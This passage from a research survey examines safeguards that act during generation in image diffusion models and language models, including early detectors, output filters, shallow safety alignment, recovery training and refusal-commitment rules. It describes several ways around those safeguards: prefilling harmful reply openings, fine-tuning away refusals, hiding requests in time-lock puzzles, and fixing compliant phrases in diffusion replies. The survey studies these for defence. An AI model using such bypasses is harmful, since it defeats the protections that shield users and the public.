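D_t measures the effect of the prompt, and Li and colleagues scored the detector on whether it recognised unsafe prompts. CSTI may therefore be using the image network mostly to classify the prompt, with little information about the particular picture. This matters when a harmless prompt produces an unsafe picture only with some starting noise, as "body" prompts did in the first tests of safe latent diffusion. The scoring also counts it as a success when CSTI stops a hostile prompt that would not have produced anything unsafe. Li and colleagues accept this, arguing that even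 a failed attack can spoil the picture.

CSTI sets its threshold using 200 harmless prompts, which should keep false positives to 7.5% or less if the service's harmless traffic resembles those prompts. In tests, the full version wrongly stopped 4.2% of harmless prompts. Versions that used only step 5, 10 or 15 wrongly stopped 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%. These rates exceed the intended limit, so the test prompts evidently differed from those used to set the threshold. A service would have to reset the threshold on its own traffic. On harmless prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones, the full version wrongly stopped 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, after adjustment on 200 such prompts.

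### How much early stopping saves

The savings reported for these detectors apply only to the runs they stop, and most services should stop few runs. Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe, and a detector stops 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it stops 95 unsafe ones and 495 harmless ones. If each stop saves two-thirds of a run, the service saves about 4% of its computing, and more than four-fifths of that saving comes from refusing harmless requests.

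Saving computing time is therefore a weak reason to add a detector to an ordinary service, although it could matter during a large attack. A better reason is to prevent illegal pictures from ever being made. A detector could also trigger stronger safety guidance for suspicious runs instead of stopping them, so that a false alarm would somewhat reduce the picture's quality rather than leave the user without one.

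T2S2 decodes the clean estimate, compares it with a short text such as "nudity" using CLIP, and intervenes at the first step where the match exceeds a threshold. Harmless prompts take almost no longer than usual, because few of them trigger an intervention. This adaptive timing balanced safety and picture quality better than intervening at a fixed step.

The method stops checking if nothing triggers it in the first 10 of 28 steps, so it can miss content that becomes visible later. It also performs worse as the list of concepts grows. When Sakurai and colleagues added two cartoon characters and an artist's style to the list, the share of hostile prompts that still produced nudity rose from 23% to 34%, and FID rose from 13.0 to 27.2. Their nudity figures count bare feet, bellies and armpits as exposure, so they probably overstate the amount of unsafe content both with and without the method.

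### Whether a picture is unsafe, and where

The detectors could recognise much unsafe content 30% to 40% of the way through a run. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *SafeCtrl*, which marks the unsafe region of a picture and changes only that part. They measured how well the marked region overlapped the true one, and found that accuracy was low early on, rose sharply later, and became stable only in about the last fifth of the noise scale.

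The two findings are compatible, because recognising that a picture will show a naked person is easier than finding the person's outline. FlowGuard only has to recognise unsafe content, while SafeCtrl also has to find its outline. The test also used cars, faces and horses as stand-ins for unsafe content, since no large collection of unsafe pictures has the exact outlines marked. Nudity or a small weapon might become possible to locate at a different point during generation.

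Knowing which region to change helps protect the rest of the picture. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 586 detections without a safeguard, 48 when SafeCtrl changed the whole picture, and 55 when it changed only the marked region. Restricting the change to that region improved FID from 20.7 to 12.1. An operator can therefore act early on the whole picture or wait and make a more precise change, though layout and objects have mostly settled by then. Zhang and colleagues say that SafeCtrl intervenes mainly in the later steps, but one of their examples turns a monster into a cat, which would be surprising so late. They also describe the module as running at every step, so the timing of its effect is unclear.

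Early detection has a similar problem if the aim is to repair the image. FlowGuard classifies the image 40% of the way through a run. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, negative prompts had stopped working slightly before that point. By the time a detector has reliable evidence, it can still stop the run but may be too late to steer it.

### The same prompts for filters and early defences

Qi and colleagues ran the same tests on an output filter and several defences that act earlier, all using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own method, SafeGuider, acts before the first denoising step. It classifies the prompt using the encoding of its end marker. If the prompt looks unsafe, SafeGuider searches for words whose removal makes the encoding look safe while keeping it similar to the original.

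Their attack success rates (ASRs) are misleading because success is defined differently for different defences. An attack on an output filter counts as successful whenever the picture passes, even if the picture is harmless, whereas an attack on ESD or safe latent diffusion counts only if the picture contains nudity. On the sexual I2P prompts, the Safety Checker's ASR was 40% and ESD's was 32%, yet each removed 81% of the nudity. The share of nudity removed, as judged by NudeNet, is the fairer measure. The last column averages six sets of prompts, including two that the table leaves out.

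| Safeguard | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Checker (output filter) | 81% | 55% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| ESD | 81% | 81% | 59% | 59% | 74% |
| SafeGen | 59% | 92% | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Safe latent diffusion, medium | 51% | −4% | −24% | −5% | 16% |
| Safe latent diffusion, maximum | 68% | 29% | 41% | 43% | 50% |
| SafeGuider | 83% | 93% | 82% | 83% | 86% |

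A negative figure means the pictures contained more nudity with the safeguard than without it. SafeGen, another method that edits the model's weights, weakens the influence of the text on the picture.

The old output filter did as well as ESD on average and removed more nudity than the maximum setting of safe latent diffusion on all six sets. That setting guides the picture from the first denoising step, so guiding early was not enough to beat a mediocre filter. The comparison doesn't include newer filters or newer early methods such as Safety-Guided Flow. SafeGuider also has an advantage on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, because its classifier was trained on prompts from that collection.

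The results reverse for violence, hate and other non-sexual harms. The Safety Checker removed between 0% and 16% of the harmful content, while safe latent diffusion at its maximum setting removed 90% to 94%. The Safety Checker looks for 20 concepts such as "nude" and "porn", which may be why it missed violence. But the same study reports that it blocked 79% of the pictures from the non-sexual I2P prompts, which is hard to reconcile with removing at most 16% of the harm. The filter's exact figures for these harms are therefore doubtful, perhaps because the classifier that measured the harm also flagged the black images that replaced blocked pictures.

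All of the prompts in this comparison came from fixed lists. Qi and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks, but only against SafeGuider. The share of prompts that both got past it and produced nudity rose from 0.5% to at most 1.8%. Inputs that were better at escaping detection tended to lose their harmful meaning. This is a good result for SafeGuider, but it doesn't show how the Safety Checker, ESD or safe latent diffusion would have fared against adaptive attacks.

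The other comparisons don't settle this either. The tests of CSTI leave out output filters, and those of FlowGuard use image classifiers only on unfinished images. None of these studies tests an output filter and an in-generation defence against adaptive attacks under the same conditions. Either defence could do better in such a test. An output filter has the finished image to work with, but Qu and colleagues found that small changes to an image's pixels can fool image classifiers, especially on AI-generated images. This weakness matters less for a closed service, where users can only type prompts and so have little control over individual pixels.

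### Safeguards in deployed services

According to Yang and colleagues, filters on finished pictures are still the most widely used safeguard for image generators. Services also check prompts, which takes little computation but misses much of what the picture will show. Qi and colleagues tested three commercial text moderation services on the sexual I2P prompts. OpenAI's passed 91% of them, Amazon's 85% and Microsoft's 82%. Passing one of these prompts is not always a mistake, because many contain no explicit words and produce harmless pictures some of the time. But a later step then has to catch the unsafe pictures.

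A stricter prompt check can refuse many harmless prompts. GuardT2I, a research filter that translates the prompt's encoding back into words, passed only 25% of the sexual I2P prompts, but it also refused 48% of the harmless prompts from one collection and 73% from another, too many for any general-purpose service. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, the moderation services of Aliyun and Microsoft classified only 55% and 65% of prompts correctly, averaged over two tests. Both services are built for general text, so the results may reflect the unusual wording of image prompts as much as the quality of the services.

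Sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift spread widely online in January 2024. Qu and colleagues cite this well-known failure as a reason to have image filters, but they do not identify which safeguards were in place or how the images got past them. Without those details, we can't tell from this case whether an earlier intervention would have worked better than a filter.

### A theoretical limit on filtering

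Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that no filter outside a model can guarantee safety. Their theorems are about language models and rely on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a set amount of computing to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, according to the standard assumption, has to square the number t times in a row, and extra processors do not help.

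The first theorem, on prompt filters, shows that a malicious user can hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt by encrypting it so that reading it requires solving such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time can recover the request and follow it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. Two other versions of the theorem cover more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the user through a secret or public key.

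The theorem relies on strong assumptions and shows only that someone could build a model for which no fast prompt filter works, not that existing models can be misused this way. Ball and colleagues admit that the behaviour of this model is contrived, but they point out that weaknesses which looked artificial in cryptography have led to real attacks, including one in 2016 that cost users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system over $60 million.

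The theorem about output filters is more relevant to the choice an image service faces. It holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. However, its proof uses a specially constructed model and definition of harm. An output counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution, so no efficient filter can recognise the harm. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind harder cases, such as a long business plan whose wording subtly leads to discrimination.

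Nudity and graphic violence are visible in the picture, so the theorem has little bearing on them. Image filters miss hateful symbols because the filters lack the relevant information or because the policy is unclear, and neither problem is cryptographic. The theorem would be more relevant to a picture with a hidden message.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to involve the model's internals. CSTI, which reads activations, and concept erasure, which changes weights, both do this. But Ball and colleagues' theorems show only that outside filters can fail in certain constructed cases, not that a detector with access to the internals would succeed in them. They also don't establish which denoising step such a detector should examine.

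## Early tokens and planning in left-to-right language models

Safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, also has most of its effect on the first few tokens of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after safety training, using 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge.

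### What a refusal opening can do

After safety training, Llama's replies to these requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test the effect of the opening alone, the researchers inserted a refusal phrase at the start of replies from the base models, which had no safety training. The share of harmful replies from the Llama base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. "I apologize, but I cannot" produced the lowest share for both models.

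The base models had learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by refusing rarely goes on to help, so safety training can make a model look safe just by making a few opening words of refusal more likely.

Qi and colleagues then checked whether it works this way in practice. They collected harmful answers to the same requests from another model. At each position k, they compared the next-token predictions of the safety-trained and base models, given the request x and the harmful answer h up to that point:

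D_k = Σ_y P_safe(y | x, h_<k) · ln [P_safe(y | x, h_<k) / P_base(y | x, h_<k)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y. It is called the KL divergence, and it is zero when the two predictions are identical. Suppose the base model would open with a refusal 30% of the time and the safety-trained model 97% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only two options, the divergence at the first position is about 1.04. If, partway through a harmful answer, the chance of turning to a refusal is 1% for the base model and 2% for the trained one, the divergence there is only about 0.004.

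In both pairs of models, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. People who write example replies for training don't write refusals that start by complying. And in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

The safeguard is therefore easy to get past. When a reply already began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. This resembles the relay experiment, in which models with an erased concept finished pictures that the original model had started. Even after 40 harmful tokens, however, 43% of the replies were not harmful, so the training has some effect later in the reply.

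### Training a model to recover

The proposed remedy is to train on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 such examples. Half the time the refusal came at the start as usual, and half the time after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

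| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised hostile prompts, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised hostile prompts, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

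The cost was small. In a comparison of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These results are good evidence that depth matters, but the harmful openings used in the tests were well within the range of the training examples. The optimised prompts were also designed to produce a compliant opening, which is no longer enough once a model can recover. An attacker who targeted a later part of the reply might do better.

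Recovery training gave less protection against deliberate retraining. Just six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the ASR of the original chat model from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes in its predictions were again at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore tried protecting those tokens directly. Their training method multiplies the learning signal for the token at position t by

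w_t = 2 / (1 + e^(−β_t · Δ_t)), with Δ_t = ln P_original − ln P_new

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the token more likely than the original did. The constant β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, its weight is about 0.02 at the third position and 0.89 at the tenth, so training almost stops changing the opening but continues to change later tokens.

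With ordinary training on the harmful examples, ASR reached 88.9% for Llama and 81.6% for Gemma. The protected method held it to 4.6% and 1.9%. The protected method also helped when the new data were harmless: training Llama to summarise conversations raised ASR to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% under ordinary training, and the summaries were nearly as good. It reduced performance more on mathematics problems, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

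A company that lets customers train its model could require this method, but someone who has downloaded the weights would use ordinary training.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Shallow alignment persisted in newer models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested several families of open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. These models refused nearly all the harmful requests in one standard collection, but they refused less than 10% of the time when the reply began with 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, although it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

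The test counts a refusal only if a standard phrase such as "I cannot" appears within the next 50 tokens. A reply that turned harmless without using such a phrase would count as a failure, so these figures probably overstate the harm. This may be one reason they look worse than the 2024 results for Llama, where GPT-4 judged the content of the replies.

Researchers still describe the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deep alignment an open challenge, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) treats the shallowness of current safety training as established. Both rely on earlier work by Qi and colleagues for these claims, so they reflect researchers' views more than new measurements.

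*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, averaged over 200 answers. With a standard training method, the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3. Training in stages raised it to 9.0, averaged over three models, and made the models more resistant to harmful openings. Developers can therefore make safety training less shallow by changing the training method.

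There is less evidence about the strongest current systems. Claude Sonnet 4 was released in May 2025, and the result for it may not apply to models released in late 2026.

### Predicting an answer before it exists

The experiment with base models shows that a refusal opening influences the rest of the reply and doesn't merely reflect a decision the model has already made, because the researchers chose the opening and the replies changed. Other research suggests that models also settle some content before they write anything.

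*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks, called probes, to predict features of a model's finished reply from its internal activations, recorded after it had read the prompt but before it produced its first token. The probes predicted the length of the reply, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question and whether that answer would be correct. Their predictions were far from perfect but clearly better than chance, and the probes still worked to some extent on similar tasks from other datasets.

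Dong and colleagues also ran the probes that predicted the animal and the correctness of the answer at later points in the reply. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. The models had little access to the information the probes used, and did much worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their own replies.

*LARFT* (2026) likewise finds that a reply's final length can be read at the first generated token, mainly from about the tenth layer onwards.

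Exact wording is much harder to predict. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that on ordinary text, probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that on text from an artificial grammar, the activations before the output mostly carry information about the next few tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) concludes that models of the size it tested prepare little information specifically for later use.

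Broad features of a reply thus become readable before its details, as they do in image generators. But predicting a feature doesn't prove that the model has planned it. A probe might predict the number of steps in a reply from the difficulty of the problem, which is a property of the prompt. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later output, although the task requires no planning. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activations they read cause the features they predict.

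### Changing the plan

To show that a model uses a plan, researchers have to alter the plan and see whether the output changes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" had become active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

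When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit. They also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 random poems, whether or not the word fitted. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. When they tried the intervention at different positions in one poem, it worked only at the line break.

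That is strong evidence of planning in one model, but the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan ahead.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token at the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without the intervention.

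The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. To test this, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. The model chose the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme in lines written without the intervention, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading up to the new rhyme. In a second task, steering the model towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" changed the preceding article from "an" to "a".

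Ma and Rui show why it is risky to infer a plan from a successful probe. In the largest models of three families, their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although the probes worked well. Those two models seem to attend to the last word of the first line throughout the second line and make little use of the information at the line break.

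These results are compatible with those of Maar and colleagues, who also found that steering the last word worked in every model but steering the line break had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of Gemma. However, steering the last word is a less convincing test of planning because it may simply change which word the model rhymes with, so the changes to the intervening words are better evidence.

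Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter standard for planning, which requires an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the text before it. They found this over short distances in Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they studied had features for "accountant" that made it produce "an". Turning those features off reduced the probability of "an". But in couplets, even the larger models rarely planned far ahead.

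These experiments studied rhymes, articles and short answers, and none tested whether a model plans a harmful answer in advance. Such an answer may contain hundreds of sentences, whereas a plan for a rhyme constrains only one word. Work cited in *Beyond Safe Data* provides the closest evidence. It found that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether the model refuses. A developer could monitor or strengthen that direction before the first token, but someone with the weights could suppress it just as easily.

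### Critical windows in written reasoning

Some decisions come well after the opening of a reply. In *Blink of an eye*, Li and colleagues applied their critical-window theory to text by cutting off the end of a reply and having the model write it again. If the new ending usually reaches the same answer, the answer was already settled at the cut.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B filled in five blanks, each with two options, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". Across 10,000 replies, the chance of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the first letters of each choice appeared. The theory predicts this, but the format of the task made any other result unlikely.

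The tests on reasoning problems are more informative. Li and colleagues took 400 questions from each of seven datasets, cut the model's responses at different points, and regenerated the ending 100 times from each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the same answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On one mathematics dataset, critical windows appeared in 42.2% of Llama's responses, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen-2.5's. In one example, the window fell where the model first wrote the key formula.

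Answers with a critical window were also less accurate than those without one. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points for Qwen on one collection to 73 for Llama on another. The comparison doesn't show whether sudden commitments lead to mistakes or harder problems produce both.

Many answers had no window by this definition. The model may have settled on them almost at once, or gradually. Li and colleagues describe a simple gradual case, in which each step is correct with probability 0.5 + Δ if the model is solving the problem well and 0.5 − Δ if it is solving it badly. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² steps, or roughly 100 if Δ is 0.1.

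Refusal is the clearest case in Li and colleagues' theory. They assume that safe and harmful replies look the same before the first token, and that safe replies always open with some form of refusal. The window then covers only the first few tokens. Recovery examples weaken the second assumption by creating safe replies that start out like harmful ones, which in theory explains why these examples help. But Li and colleagues assume this window rather than measure it. Their experiments on reasoning suggest that a longer answer can also change direction at later points, which a check on the opening would miss.

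### Safety at the start of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can also intervene at the start of that reasoning. SAFEPATH (2025) trains such a model to begin its reasoning about a harmful request with a short phrase about safety and leaves the rest unconstrained. The method relies on this opening to influence what follows, much as a refusal phrase did in the base models.

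*ShallowDefend* gives the model more tokens to reach a decision. Before answering, the model writes an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. The paper finds that the predictions of models with and without safety training differ throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision token, and gradually converge afterwards.

*ShallowDefend* claims that this keeps the benefits of acting early without creating a single point of attack. It is reasonable to expect the benefits to remain, since an assessment can reflect more of a conversation than a stock refusal phrase can. But it is doubtful that the single point of attack is gone, because it has moved from the first word of the reply to the decision token. If the two versions behave alike after the decision, the safety training offers little protection once a wrong decision has let the answer begin.

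### Checking throughout the reply

Zhang and colleagues propose Any-Depth Alignment, a method that keeps checking a reply as it gets longer. It uses the marker that chat software places before each assistant turn. During safety training, models learn to refuse right after this marker. They found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful reply often makes the model switch to refusing.

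The simpler version of the method needs no training. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system copies the reply so far, inserts the marker into the copy and has the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal to the user and stops. Otherwise it deletes the copy and continues the original reply.

The second version inserts the marker but generates nothing. A linear classifier reads the model's activations at the marker and stops the reply if they indicate harm. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. On held-out conversations, it was over 99.5% accurate across the model families they tested.

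The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B when the reply began with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The ranges cover four collections of harmful requests. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

| Safeguard | Harmful replies refused or stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 0–1% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 12.8% |
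| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (separate classifier) | 91–95% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (separate classifier) | 96–100% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, new refusal | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, linear classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

Recovery training did well in tests with up to 40 tokens but failed about half the time at 500. The linear classifier stayed close to 100% in replies that began with up to 2,500 harmful tokens. The version without training raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 harmful tokens.

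The last column should be read carefully, because a check can only add to the refusals of the model it monitors. Gemma already refuses 14.0% of harmless requests, and using the linear classifier would not lower that rate.

With the linear classifier, the method also reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on Gemma across four kinds of hostile prompt from more than 50% to 2%. Recovery training gave no protection against one of these attacks, with an ASR of 94% compared with 92% for the ordinary model. All four are standard attacks on language models, and none was designed to fool the classifier as well, so the method was not tested against adaptive attacks.

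Further training weakened the linear classifier much less than it weakened the effect of recovery training. After only 50 steps of harmless training, the refusal rate of the recovery-trained Gemma at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The classifier still caught over 99% of harmful replies after 1,000 such steps, and about 90% after training on harmful material. The model's activations therefore still distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones after it had largely stopped refusing.

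Harmful and harmless conversations also became easier to tell apart from these activations as the reply grew. Immediately after the prompt, they looked much alike at the marker. FlowGuard, which checks unfinished images, also became more accurate later in the run. Early activations may contain a rough plan, but a detector has more information once some of the text has been written.

### Classifiers that watch the output

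Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian are the text equivalents of an output filter. They are separate models that read the request and the reply and decide whether to block. An operator can run them while the language model is still writing, although Zhang and colleagues argue that such classifiers usually act only after the reply is complete, when a user may already have read it. In their tests with hostile prompts, the researchers ran them every 25 tokens, and the better ones did about as well as the linear classifier.

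On safety alone, reading the model's activations has only a small advantage. Granite Guardian caught at least 95.6% of harmful replies in every collection, compared with 99.7% for the linear classifier. Llama Guard caught fewer, and its false alarms depended heavily on the subject. It flagged 13.2% of questions from a general knowledge test but only 1.3% of the harmless requests with alarming words.

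The difference in computing time is larger. A separate classifier has to read the reply from the beginning at each check, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens. The linear classifier takes about 25 milliseconds at any length, because it reuses computation the model has already done. Checking a reply of that length every 25 tokens requires 400 checks. If the time per check grows steadily with length, the separate classifier would need about 100 seconds in total and the linear one about 10. An operator could run the separate classifier in parallel on other hardware, which would avoid most of the delay, but would still have to pay for the computation.

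The linear classifier needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through another firm's service can't use the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who runs an open model can remove the checks, just as they can remove safety guidance from an image generator.

### How text differs from images

In coarse-to-fine image generation, the broad content of a picture rarely changes after the early steps. A left-to-right language model can't revise a token it has written, but it can still start a harmful answer and then refuse in the next sentence, so the opening tokens don't determine the rest of the reply.

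Early steps also matter for different reasons in image and text generation. In image generation, the noise largely determines the order of decisions. In text, refusals come first because developers train models on replies that begin with them, and recovery training can partly change that pattern.

However, a late refusal can't undo what the user has already read. If a model gives the dangerous part of an answer in its first 80 tokens, a check at token 100 comes too late. An image service avoids this problem because users normally see only the finished picture. A text service could similarly hold back each stretch of text until it has passed a check, which would add a short delay. More frequent checks would shorten the delay but use more compute and give the classifier less new text to judge each time.

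## Early commitment in diffusion language models

A left-to-right model generates the first words of a reply before the rest. Tests on such models therefore can't show whether a refusal opening works because the model commits to it early or because it comes at the start of the reply. Diffusion language models let researchers test the two separately, because the sampler usually fills in the most confident predictions first, wherever they are in the reply. A researcher can place a phrase in the middle of the reply before generation starts, or insert a word at the front halfway through.

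Wang and colleagues ran such tests on two open models, LLaDA and Dream. They used each model's base version, which has no safety training, and its instruction-tuned version, which usually refuses harmful requests.

### Refusals by step and by position

In the instruction-tuned models, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. Early steps and leading positions tend to coincide here too, so an experiment has to separate their effects.

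Before denoising began, the researchers fixed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different places in a 128-token reply, then let the base models fill in the rest. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on a standard set of harmful requests.

| Where the refusal stands | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed refusal | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| Front of the reply | 7.7% | 10.9% |
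| One-eighth of the way in | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| A quarter of the way in | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three-quarters of the way in | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Position clearly matters, since the refusal was present from the start of generation in every case and still worked best at the front of the response. But for LLaDA, even a refusal placed three-quarters of the way through the response halved the ASR. The network fills each gap using the text on both sides, so a refusal can influence the words before it. Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments strongly affect safety wherever they appear in the response. The results support this well for LLaDA but only weakly for Dream, which lost most of the benefit when the refusal was at the last position.

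A second test varied the step, from 1 to 64, at which the sampler wrote in a single refusal word. In the base models, the benefit faded after step 8. In the instruction-tuned models, it was largely gone by steps 16 to 32. The sampler wrote the word only if the model already ranked it first at some masked position. Fewer positions are masked later in the run, so the sampler probably had fewer chances to intervene, which may explain part of the decline. Writing the same word at the same position at every tested step would be a cleaner test.

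Fixing a compliant phrase in the reply before denoising makes even safety-trained models much more likely to give harmful answers. Whoever controls the early stage can therefore influence how safe the reply is, and this includes users of a closed service if it lets them fix parts of the reply.

### Refusals that appear and fade

Wang and colleagues also studied why the safety-trained models sometimes fail to refuse. They built a list of refusal words from the tokens that safety training made more likely early in the run, and checked whether any of these words became the top prediction at one of the first 16 positions.

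This happened in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the sampler committed to a refusal word in only 4% of them. In safe answers, the figures were 100% and 98%. Dream showed the same pattern, with 96% and 2% for unsafe answers. Refusal words also kept a noticeable share of the probability for longer in safe answers. For LLaDA, the longest unbroken stretch averaged 21 steps in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones.

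The researchers infer that unsafe answers often begin with some tendency to refuse, which fades before the sampler acts on it. The 98% probably overstates how often this happens, because LLaDA's ten leading refusal words include "but", "information" and "provide", any of which could be the top prediction in a reply that was never going to be a refusal. The researchers removed words that were also common in harmless replies, but the replies they checked were answers to programming problems, where such words are probably rare. The difference in duration is more convincing because the researchers used the same list for safe and unsafe answers.

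### Writing the refusal before it fades

Their remedy, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), changes only the rule for which tokens to write, so it needs no training. It operates during the first eight denoising steps and on the first eight positions of the reply. At each step it does the following for every position that is still masked:

1. It adds up the probabilities of all the refusal words. It does the same for ten words that suggest compliance, such as "sure" and "here".
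2. It checks that the refusal total reaches a threshold, which is 0.59% for LLaDA and 0.22% for Dream. The total must also exceed the compliance total by at least 0.1 percentage points, and a refusal word must be among the ten most likely tokens.
3. If the position passes these checks at three steps in a row, the sampler writes in the most likely refusal word. If it fails once, the count returns to zero.
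4. After writing two such words in a reply, the rule stops.

The thresholds come from the totals on harmless prompts and are very low. Suppose refusal words have a combined probability of 2% at the first position and compliance words 1%. If one of the refusal words is among the top ten, three such steps are enough for RAEC to write it, even though the model assigns 97% of the probability to other words.

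| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| ASR, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, HarmBench | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| ASR, HarmBench with an attack on diffusion models | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.5% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy, arithmetic problems | 54.7% | 54.4% | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Accuracy, sorting news by topic | 82.3% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.3% |

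RAEC roughly halved Dream's ASR on HarmBench, but the gains for LLaDA were modest. The rise on StrongREJECT is about one extra unsafe reply in 300. LLaDA's ASR fell from 48% to 36% against an attack that revises its prompts based on the model's replies.

One of the checks on RAEC's settings casts doubt on the smaller differences. On a set of attacked JailbreakBench prompts, LLaDA's ASR was 8% without RAEC, 6% with it, and 5% when the researchers shortened the window to two steps. A two-step window can't satisfy a three-step requirement, so the rule should never have been triggered. Either the researchers also relaxed the requirement, or results vary between runs by more than the improvement they attribute to RAEC.

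The accuracy tests also barely measure the most likely side effect, refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, because arithmetic and news stories rarely resemble harmful requests. With thresholds this low, an operator would need to test for such refusals before using the rule.

### When early commitment causes mistakes

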